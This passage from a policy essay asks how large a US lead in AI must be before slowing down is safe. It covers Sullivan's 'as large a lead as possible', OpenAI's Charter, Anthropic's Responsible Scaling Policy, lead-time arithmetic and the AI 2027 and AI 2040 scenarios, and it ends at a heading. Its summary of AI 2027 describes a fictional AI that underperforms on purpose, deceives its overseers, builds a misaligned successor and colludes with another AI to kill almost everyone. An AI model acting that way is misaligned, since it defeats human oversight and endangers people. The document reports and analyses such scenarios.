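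Amodei had repeated the idea in January, and he returned to slowing down in far more detail in his essays of September and November 2026, so the paper does not show that he had abandoned it by May 2026. The paper is Anthropic's case for export controls, while the other two texts give Amodei's own views. Still, legislators who read only the paper would learn how large a lead Anthropic wanted, but not that its chief executive had suggested giving up a quarter of it.

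In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outside examiners test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The proposal specifies what would trigger government action and who would decide, which the earlier texts do not. It applies whatever the size of the US lead. But it governs the release of models, so a company whose model failed could keep training the next one, and development would not necessarily slow.

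Amodei justified the new rules by saying that the risks were now clearly here, pointing above all to what Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He expected serious risks from AI acting on its own to follow soon. In the 2025 footnote, only this second kind of danger was described as something that might make a slowdown possible, so by his account the condition had not yet been met. He wrote that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he did not want to design them yet. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policies had made him wary of fixed lists, because requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the largest risks were not listed.

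In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a lead brings that much military power, the six months in his example are a lot to give up, and a government that accepts the comparison will want very good evidence of danger before giving them up.

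## Advocates who set no size at which the lead is large enough

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Until then the United States had aimed to stay ahead by a roughly fixed distance. Sullivan was talking about computer chips, but Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra later applied the same phrase to AI in Senate testimony.

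### From a couple of generations to as much as possible

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the earlier export control policy as a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". A generation is one step in chip-making technology, and a new one has tended to arrive every two or three years. On a sliding scale, American companies may sell a rival older products once they have better ones. This policy set a size for the lead, so an official could count the generations between the best American chips and the best ones China could get, and conclude that the lead was large enough to allow a sale.

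Sullivan said the strategic environment had changed and that some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, were too fundamental for the old approach. He called computing a "force multiplier", because advances in it speed up work in many other fields, and described a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake the United States. These are good reasons to want a lead of more than two generations, but they do not explain why he named no figure, since he could have asked for four or five.

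The words "as possible" imply a limit set by cost and feasibility. Sullivan promised to consult industry and to tailor the controls to national security concerns. His government might therefore stop widening the lead because the next step was too expensive, but never because the lead was already big enough.

Sullivan's formula allows a slowdown in AI. A government could keep its lead in chips as large as possible while having its companies develop AI models slowly, which is close to what Amodei proposes. The formula conflicts with a slowdown when someone applies it to the models themselves, because every month of slower development then leaves the lead smaller than it could have been.

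After leaving office in 2025, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China. His 2022 formula cannot serve as that definition because no lead would be large enough to satisfy it.

Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, has a slightly more modest aim than Sullivan. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung criticises the government for running export controls with "unclear objectives" and proposes preserving the existing gap in chip production, whereas Sullivan's goal would require it to grow wherever it could. Chung puts the American stock of advanced AI chips at roughly ten times China's, but does not say whether a fivefold advantage would also be enough.

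### Dominance as the goal

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Because the goal is to enhance dominance as well as sustain it, no lead is large enough to complete it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Other countries decide whether to challenge the United States. China could fall five years behind and keep trying to catch up, and America's position would still be challenged.

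The plan's introduction, which Asia Times quotes, comes closer to a measure. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This test is much easier to pass, because a country can have the largest ecosystem by a small margin. The United States passes it by a factor of ten on Chung's count of chips, but may already be failing it in open models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, puts China ahead in open models and reports three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

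The introduction also compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear end point. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, American astronauts did so in 1969, and the last crew flew there in 1972. The White House names no comparable end point for AI.

Officials do not agree on whether the United States is already dominant in AI. The January order is written as if it is, while the plan's introduction describes a race to become dominant. At the plan's launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said that America must "continue to be the dominant force", according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

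Advocates were no more specific in 2026 about how large the lead should be. In July the Washington Examiner published *Trump sees the China threat*, an op-ed by the Republican congressman Babin (2026), under a headline saying America must do "whatever it takes" to win. That phrase sets no limit on the lead or on what America should sacrifice for it. In September, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also said the United States must keep its lead over China.

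*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports of two other statements from that week. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. If China kept going, that would be true of any moratorium longer than the lead, but a country a year ahead could stop for a month and still be ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was important to stay ahead. This sounds similar, but any lead above zero would meet his standard, so it leaves room to slow down, although he did not propose doing so.

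### The argument that a lost lead is gone for good

The best case for never slowing down rests on recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up its own development, the country in front should also improve fastest. If a rival overtakes it, the rival gains that advantage, and the former leader falls further behind however hard it works.

An op-ed contributor makes a version of this argument in the Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*. The writer compares the contest to a relay in which every stage involves faster technology, so each American delay throws China further forward, and "falling behind may mean never catching up." American dominance and sovereignty would end, and Americans would not get them back in their lifetimes. The writer accepts that AI can easily get out of control and that caution would make sense in normal times, but thinks those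 times are over. Leavy reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of a finish line. One of the two ways he sees to win is to reach superintelligence first, and he thinks Amodei's proposed slowdown threatens that. (The other is to supply the open model on which everyone else builds.)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the United States leads and its better AI lets it do research one and a half times as fast as its rival. In a year it would make eighteen months of progress at the rival's pace, so its lead would grow by six months. If the rival took the lead and gained the same advantage, the United States would fall another six months behind every year, even at full speed. It could therefore never recover from slowing down too much, but it would still be ahead if it had gone faster than it needed to.

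### Why the argument gives a large leader room to slow

The same numbers also describe a leader that has not been overtaken. If it does research one and a half times as fast as its rival, it can drop to two-thirds of its full speed and stay exactly as far ahead. In general, a leader whose research is m times as fast as its rival's can work at a fraction s of full speed without losing ground, where

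s = 1 / m

If m is 2, the leader can work at half speed indefinitely, but if m is 1.1, it can slow by only about 9 percent. The more strongly AI speeds up AI research, the more the leader can slow down without losing any of its lead.

A leader can also lose some ground and recover it, because the loss becomes permanent only when the rival overtakes. A country that is 24 months ahead and stops completely for six is still 18 months ahead, and if its research is still one and a half times as fast as its rival's, it regains the six months within a year. A country that is three months ahead and does the same ends up three months behind, and on the argument's assumptions it never recovers. So the premise supports a rule against slowing when the lead is small or its size is unknown, but not a rule against slowing however large the lead is.

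Someone who wants the largest possible lead would still object to pausing in the 24-month case. But the leader never comes close to losing its lead in that case, so the danger of losing it forever does not strengthen the objection.

If the leader's speed advantage comes from better models, it shrinks as the rival catches up, but an advantage that comes from more chips can outlast the lead in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American advantage comes mostly from chips. He considers a leading American company with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed does not rise in proportion to the number of chips, so he estimates that the company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. By the formula above, it could work at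 a little over half speed without falling behind.

Parrack's estimate also casts doubt on the claim that a lost lead is gone for good. An American company whose Chinese rival had caught up would still be moving faster and could pull ahead again. The advantage in chips might not be enough if China were already far ahead, because Chinese researchers would then have much better AI to help them. But a government that misjudged a slowdown by a month or two would probably have time to recover.

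Going at full speed can also slow progress. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If every delay helps China, as the Washington Examiner's contributor writes, then delays caused by haste help China too.

Leads also may not grow on their own. Chung calls the American lead "neither self-sustaining nor guaranteed", and blames smuggling, weak enforcement and a compliance failure at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that supplied Huawei with millions of advanced chips. A leader whose advantage shrinks in this way has less room to slow down. But a Chinese lead might erode too, and the United States could catch up again.

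An advocate of never slowing would need to show that Chinese leads last and American ones do not. This could be true if China guarded its secrets better or had fewer chips to lose to smugglers. But China's leading companies release many of their best models openly, so Beijing would have to end that practice before a Chinese lead became hard to copy.

### What an advocate of full speed could reply

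An advocate could answer that nobody knows how far ahead the United States is. Chinese companies may have better models than they have released, and the Chinese government may run a secret project. Suppose American officials estimate their lead at six months but could be wrong by four. The true lead might be only two months, in which case a three-month pause would lose it.

This reply justifies keeping a reserve as large as the possible error in estimating the lead. If the estimate could be off by four months, a leader that believes it is six months ahead can safely give up at most two months of its lead, while one that believes it is 24 months ahead can give up as many as 20. The reply would rule out slowing down at any size of lead only if China could secretly match the best American systems no matter how far behind its visible systems were. That is hard to believe when the lead is very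 large, given Amodei's point that frontier-scale chip purchases are difficult to hide.

Theft is a more serious worry, because it could wipe out a lead of any size. But a country that develops AI at full speed is just as exposed. Parrack thinks slower development would give American companies time to improve their security.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might put all its chips into one project while American companies kept theirs separate. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. If five American companies shared that power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, which would leave much less room for a slowdown than a ninefold lead.

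Some advocates may care less about who has the best model than about how a country could use its models in a war. Parrack replies that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one). On these figures, the United States could lose its lead in models without losing the military contest, provided that China's models did not then move far ahead.

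The argument about permanent loss also applies to losing control of a very capable AI system, since people might never regain control. A government therefore has to compare two losses that may both be irreversible. That comparison depends on the size of the lead, because a government that slows down is much more likely to lose its lead if it is two months ahead than if it is two years ahead.

China could make a slowdown safer by slowing down as well. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026), the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands argues that if Washington is considering a pause or a slower pace, it needs to get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. Setting no limit on the American lead makes that harder, because Chinese leaders have little reason to hold back if they expect the United States to use their restraint to get further ahead. Bauschard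 asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Chinese experts whom Qi cites already believe that both sides of the American debate want to contain their country.

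## Company policies that make slowing down depend on who is ahead

Two AI companies have made written commitments that come close to a stopping condition. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a responsible rival that was about to succeed first. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy provides for a delay when Anthropic is well ahead. Both commitments depend on the company's position relative to all its competitors, including American ones, so a large American lead over China is not enough to trigger either.

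### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

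In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, the leader has no reason to cut safety if the second team drops out. OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI. In the model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to zero, meaning that a team hardly minds if a rival wins, so even a small lead would be enough for the leader to take full safety precautions.

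The only important term OpenAI defined is AGI, which means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Value-aligned" presumably describes a project that shares the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits widely and avoiding undue concentration of power, but OpenAI gave no criteria for judging this. "Safety-conscious" could describe any company that publishes safety research, or only one that would delay a product over safety concerns. "Success" might mean building AGI or building it safely. If a project has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and an even chance that the result is safe, it meets the threshold under the first meaning but not the second, because its chance of building safe AGI is 30 percent.

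OpenAI also did not specify whose estimate of the chances would count or what stopping would involve. Stopping could mean ending its research while still selling products, or handing over its staff and chips.

The two-year figure indicates when the companies should start talking, but not how far behind OpenAI must be before it gives way. If a rival two months ahead of OpenAI has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI's own chance is probably almost as good.

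### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

OpenAI used to cite the clause as evidence of its good intentions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The clause and the rest of the Charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *November update*.

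In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that leave out the commitment to step aside. In the closest passage, Altman (2026), *Our principles*, predicts periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That suggests a joint pause, but the passage includes no condition that would trigger one, and OpenAI would keep its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

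Altman did not mention the Charter or withdraw it, although he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. Since the restructuring, OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the clause still binds it or how it would decide that a rival qualified, so a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

Another commitment that depended on AGI seems to have ended the day after Altman's principles appeared. Willison recounts that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Microsoft therefore had money at stake in how AGI was defined and a reason to demand a clear ruling. By contrast, no rival is known to have a contract entitling it to OpenAI's assistance.

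### Anthropic's promise to delay if it leads

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in February 2026. The policy's delay clause is in an appendix on competitors. Its wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is stricter about risk than press reports suggested. They described the clause as a promise to delay if Anthropic both leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

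The clause applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Once the clause applies, Anthropic has to wait until somebody can make a good case for safety, so nobody has to show that the risk is high. Doubt about the lead makes a delay less likely, because the clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead and will have to use its judgment.

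A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also does so if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. If better methods and more chips normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled rate would give about an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

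A second clause can apply even in a close race. Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay will last until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

### The earlier pause and why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points to an escape clause in a footnote to the policy, so the commitment to pause was not as unconditional as it reads.

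In 2023 Anthropic's exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

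The biggest change in 2026 was to Anthropic's default safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless. For the most dangerous future models, it now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do more. It kept the protections already in place.

Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

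Anthropic also believes that it can influence its rivals. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that other companies copy responsible practices, and that a company has more influence over them when it leads. If they would copy a pause too, the main reason for making it conditional is much weaker. Anthropic could plausibly reply that a rival gives up little by adopting a new safety technique but could lose customers by pausing. In that case, the influence Amodei describes is weakest for the precaution that requires the biggest sacrifice.

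### Objections to the new policy

Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. It would have less effect for the company to admit in a report that the risk was high while justifying a release. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, as Amodei did later in the year.

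On balance, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

Others objected that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

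Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disputed how firm the promise had been. He said in the discussion of his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that his earlier writing on such commitments had relied on government action and generally discussed escape clauses. But a passage quoted in the same discussion reads, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". Karnofsky also acknowledged that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in the new policy.

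The new clause could cause the same misunderstanding, because Anthropic can change it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in two of them it revised the threshold that determines when the delay clause applies. Anthropic (2026) described the April revision as a clarification. Under the July revision, steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

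### Three companies within two months of each other

Suppose company A is ten months from a system that can do all its AI research, company B is eleven months away and company C is twelve. Each thinks another may be ahead. None can yet make a strong argument that its system will be safe, and each would need four extra months to prepare one.

If all three had adopted Anthropic's clause, none would have to delay, because none has clear evidence that it leads. Even if A learned the true dates, it would not have to delay, because B is only a month behind, and a month is "soon" on any ordinary reading.

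Anthropic's second clause would not apply either, since no company can show that its system is safe. If B and C did the extra work and could prove it, A would have to match them. But each may wait for the others to go first, and one careless company would free the other two from this requirement. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* face a similar problem when each would stop if and only if its rivals did.

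Anthropic's old policy would have required each company to stop at the threshold unless it used the escape clause. To use it, a company would have had to conclude that a rival was about to cross the threshold without adequate safeguards, and ask the government to step in. Each company could have done this, so all three might have continued under the old policy too.

Suppose instead that all three had signed OpenAI's Charter, and that systems able to do AI research would soon lead to AGI. Each company would have two rivals with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If a company must stop whenever it suspects a rival is ahead, all three must stop, and each would be offering help to a project that had just shut down. If it must stop only when it thinks a particular rival is more likely than not to be ahead, perhaps none has to, because each divides its suspicions between two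 others. The Charter's case-by-case agreements might resolve this, but only if the companies negotiated before they knew who was ahead.

With the true dates known, B and C would still have to decide whether A was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If they decided it was, they would stop competing and help A. If that gave A the clear lead that Anthropic's clause requires, A would have to delay until it could show that its system was safe. But if a fourth company that had made no such promise were two months behind, A would not have a clear lead and would not have to delay.

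### The six questions applied to both commitments

| Question | OpenAI's Charter | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the lead | Which project is closer to AGI | Whether any competitor will soon have a highly capable model |
| Size | Not stated | "Significant", with no number of months |
| Amount to spend | OpenAI gives up its whole position | Whatever exceeds a "significant" lead |
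| What starts the slowdown | A suitable rival close to AGI | A highly capable model and a clear lead, without a strong argument for safety |
| What ends it | Nothing stated | A strong argument for safety, or the loss of a significant lead |
| Who decides | Not stated | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic's clause implies that the company would keep part of its lead in reserve, but doesn't specify how much. If the company were eight months ahead and considered three months the smallest significant lead, it could stop completely for about five months. After that, the clause would let it continue even if it still had no strong argument for safety. A rival that sped up would shorten the delay, so Anthropic could be free to resume an unsafe project just as the race became close.

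The decision would stay largely inside the company. The two officials must inform the board and the trust, and they need the approval of both if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. But the policy does not require an outsider to confirm whether Anthropic is ahead.

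### Whether the clause already applied in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

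Anthropic's models may have been close to the threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, for months. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to unpublished data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had crossed it by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

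The delay clause covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November finding may satisfy its first condition. Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them. The second condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Without Anthropic's forecasts and its assessment of its rivals, outsiders cannot tell whether the clause applies.

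Anthropic can also slow down when the clause does not require it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported one such decision at the end of November. The company may yet write a more definite rule. In October it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development for 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

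## Safety researchers' plans that set out months of lead and how to use them

Neither OpenAI's Charter nor Anthropic's policy specifies how many months of lead a company needs before it slows down. Some safety researchers and writers have tried to be more specific. They propose that a leader build up lead time while AI is still manageable, then use it for safety work when AI becomes dangerous. Most of them would prefer that the United States and China agree to slow down together.

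### Four plans for four levels of political support

AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, sorts strategies by who is willing to act. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, describes four of these strategies, labelled by letter. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, used the same letters for his own plans in October 2025.

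| Plan | Political conditions | Lead or time for safety | Marsh's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and can check on each other | About ten years, with no lead needed | At most half the risk of Plan B |
| B | The US government is committed, but there is no strong international agreement | A US lead of at least one year | Much lower than under C or D |
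| C | Companies race with little government involvement, and the leaders worry somewhat about alignment | Whatever lead they can build | Even worse than B |
| D | Companies race, and the leader is not worried about alignment | None planned | Even worse than B |

The risk is that AI systems, or a small group of people using them, seize power. Marsh's comparison of Plans A and B is a judgement and isn't based on a calculation. He writes that the risk is "at least half as likely" under Plan A, but the context shows he means at most half. He thinks C and D are the most likely plans and A the least likely.

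Plan B, also called "burn the lead", is a more developed version of the argument that a lead gives time. The government first builds a lead of a year or more by coordinating the AI projects that will cooperate and sabotaging those that will not, including Chinese ones. It next develops the most capable AI that people can still control. It then stops advancing and uses the lead for alignment research done by those systems, as Aschenbrenner also proposed.

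Waiting until then has an advantage, because a month of research by very capable AI systems could achieve much more than a month of human research today. But it leaves little room for error, because officials would have to recognise the limit of control before crossing it. If capabilities were growing as fast as in the last months of Gan's model, stopping a few weeks late could mean stopping well past the limit.

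Marsh sees no good way for Plan B to end, and he does not mention a reserve. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could also make a deal late in the race, but by then they would have many more chips to account for and would trust each other much less. Aschenbrenner wanted to make China an offer only once an American victory was clear, but Marsh wants to start planning a narrow deal as soon as possible, beginning with mutual transparency about AI progress and inspection of each other's large data centres.

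This makes him unsure whether a larger American lead is desirable. It could let the United States devote more of its resources to safety, and China would have more reason to negotiate if it expected to lose. But if China already wants a deal, a larger lead could persuade Washington that it does not need one, so a policy that improves Plan B can make Plan A less likely.

### How long a given lead lasts

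Simple arithmetic shows how much slowing a lead can pay for. Let L be the lead in months and R the reserve. As before, m is the leader's full speed relative to the rival's, and s is the fraction of it that the leader uses. Each month the rival advances by one month and the leader by m × s, so the slowdown can last

T = (L − R) / (1 − m × s)

months. (The formula applies only while m × s is below 1.)

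Suppose both sides would do research equally fast at full speed, and the leader wants to keep three months of its lead in reserve. With the twelve-month lead in Plan B, it could stop for nine months or work at half speed for eighteen. With a four-month lead, it could stop for one month or work at half speed for two. This calculation assumes that the rival's pace stays the same, but the rival would speed up if it stole a model or learned from the leader's published work.

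### The slowdown in "AI 2027"

A theft of this kind uses up most of the lead in *AI 2027*, the best-known story about an AI slowdown. The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, published it with three co-authors in April 2025. They first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

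In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, with good researchers but too few chips. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and by August the theft has cut the US lead to two months, before anyone has slowed down.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which advances AI methods about 50 times as fast as human researchers could alone. At that rate, two months would bring more than eight years of ordinary progress, so even a short pause would mean giving up a lot of capability.

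OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to the model, which suggests that it has been underperforming on purpose. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive. After an employee leaks the evidence to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

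In the racing branch, the committee continues because DeepCent is so close behind. Developers make quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The American and Chinese systems later cooperate against both countries, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

In the other branch, the committee votes to slow down. It first makes Agent-4's many copies communicate in English rather than in a form that people cannot read. This slows research considerably, but it lets the safety team establish that Agent-4 has been working against them. OpenBrain then turns Agent-4 off, goes back to older models, and trains new systems that have to reason in readable English. This requirement is close to the red line Aschenbrenner suggested. In 2028 OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with systems that remain under human control, and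 the United States makes a deal with China.

By the time OpenBrain turns Agent-4 off, it has lost most of its two-month lead. It remains competitive because the president uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing it and move most of their chips to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. China has roughly a tenth, so OpenBrain goes from having about twice as much computing power as the whole country to about five times as much.

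Parrack's estimate for a leading American company implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. On that basis, OpenBrain would go from doing research about 1.4 times as fast as China to about 2.2 times as fast. It could then work at a little under half speed without China gaining on it any further. If the government had merged the companies' chips before the crisis, OpenBrain could have slowed down by a similar amount without first losing its lead.

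Kokotajlo and Lifland's hopeful ending also depends on luck. Researchers notice the deception in time, an employee tells the public, and a few months of work are enough to build aligned systems. They wrote that they did not endorse many of the choices in this ending and that its assumptions about alignment were optimistic. The ending shows how a slowdown with a two-month lead could succeed, but it is not evidence that two months would usually be enough.

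Readers have nevertheless used the scenario to judge how much the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued in November that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead to China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google would have to coordinate. He had misremembered the scenario as placing China one to three months behind at this stage. Another user corrected him and pointed out that a leading Chinese model released in October matched a level American models had passed six months earlier. Abu Baker withdrew the comparison but still held that the companies could slow down for a month.

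A one-month pause would leave five months of a six-month lead. If a theft then shortened the lead by as much as the one in *AI 2027* did, the United States would have one month left. That might still be acceptable, but a government considering a pause should also allow for such a theft.

### "AI 2040" and a slowdown that starts in the United States

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time about what it thinks governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the Americans in the story make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart them.

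Even with a two-year lead, the most that Amodei thought possible, a country that delayed superintelligence by ten years would build it eight years after its rival. If safety work takes a decade, China would therefore have to slow down too, unless the United States can hold back Chinese development by other means. If the work takes only a year or two, a lead might be enough.

*AI 2040* includes spending a lead only as one of the alternatives. SmarterX reports that the scenario offers the 2028 presidential candidates five plans to consider, one of which, Plan C, is to "burn the lead". In Marsh's post, the plan with that nickname is Plan B.

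The material around the scenario also includes a "Domestic-first Plan A", in which the slowdown begins in the United States. Kokotajlo discussed a US-only slowdown in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Starting at home is attractive because the US government can regulate American companies without waiting for China. If the aim is still an international agreement, the US lead has to last only until the two countries reach one.

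The time this gives negotiators depends mostly on chips. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, wants to keep two months in reserve and has its companies work at half speed. If American and Chinese research would go equally fast at full speed, the formula gives negotiators eight months to reach an agreement. If American research at full speed is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack estimates for a leading company, the lead shrinks by only about 0.05 months each month. The talks could then last more than six years, though the American advantage would probably change in that time.

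An American slowdown could help or hurt the talks. It would be some evidence that the United States was not simply trying to get further ahead, which might make Chinese leaders more willing to hold back. But Marsh thinks the prospect of losing the race gives China a strong reason to want a deal, and that reason would weaken as the gap closed. The US government could preserve some of the pressure by announcing in advance that it would return to full speed if its lead shrank to a certain size.

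The politics of a slowdown may be harder than calculating the months of lead it needs. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thought the group was assuming that American leaders would adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028. The commenter also doubted that a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it to private companies, since taking them over would be simpler and more popular. A domestic slowdown requires less from China than the main plan does, but at least as much from American politicians, because they would have to restrain their own companies before China had promised anything.

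### Scott Alexander's fallback

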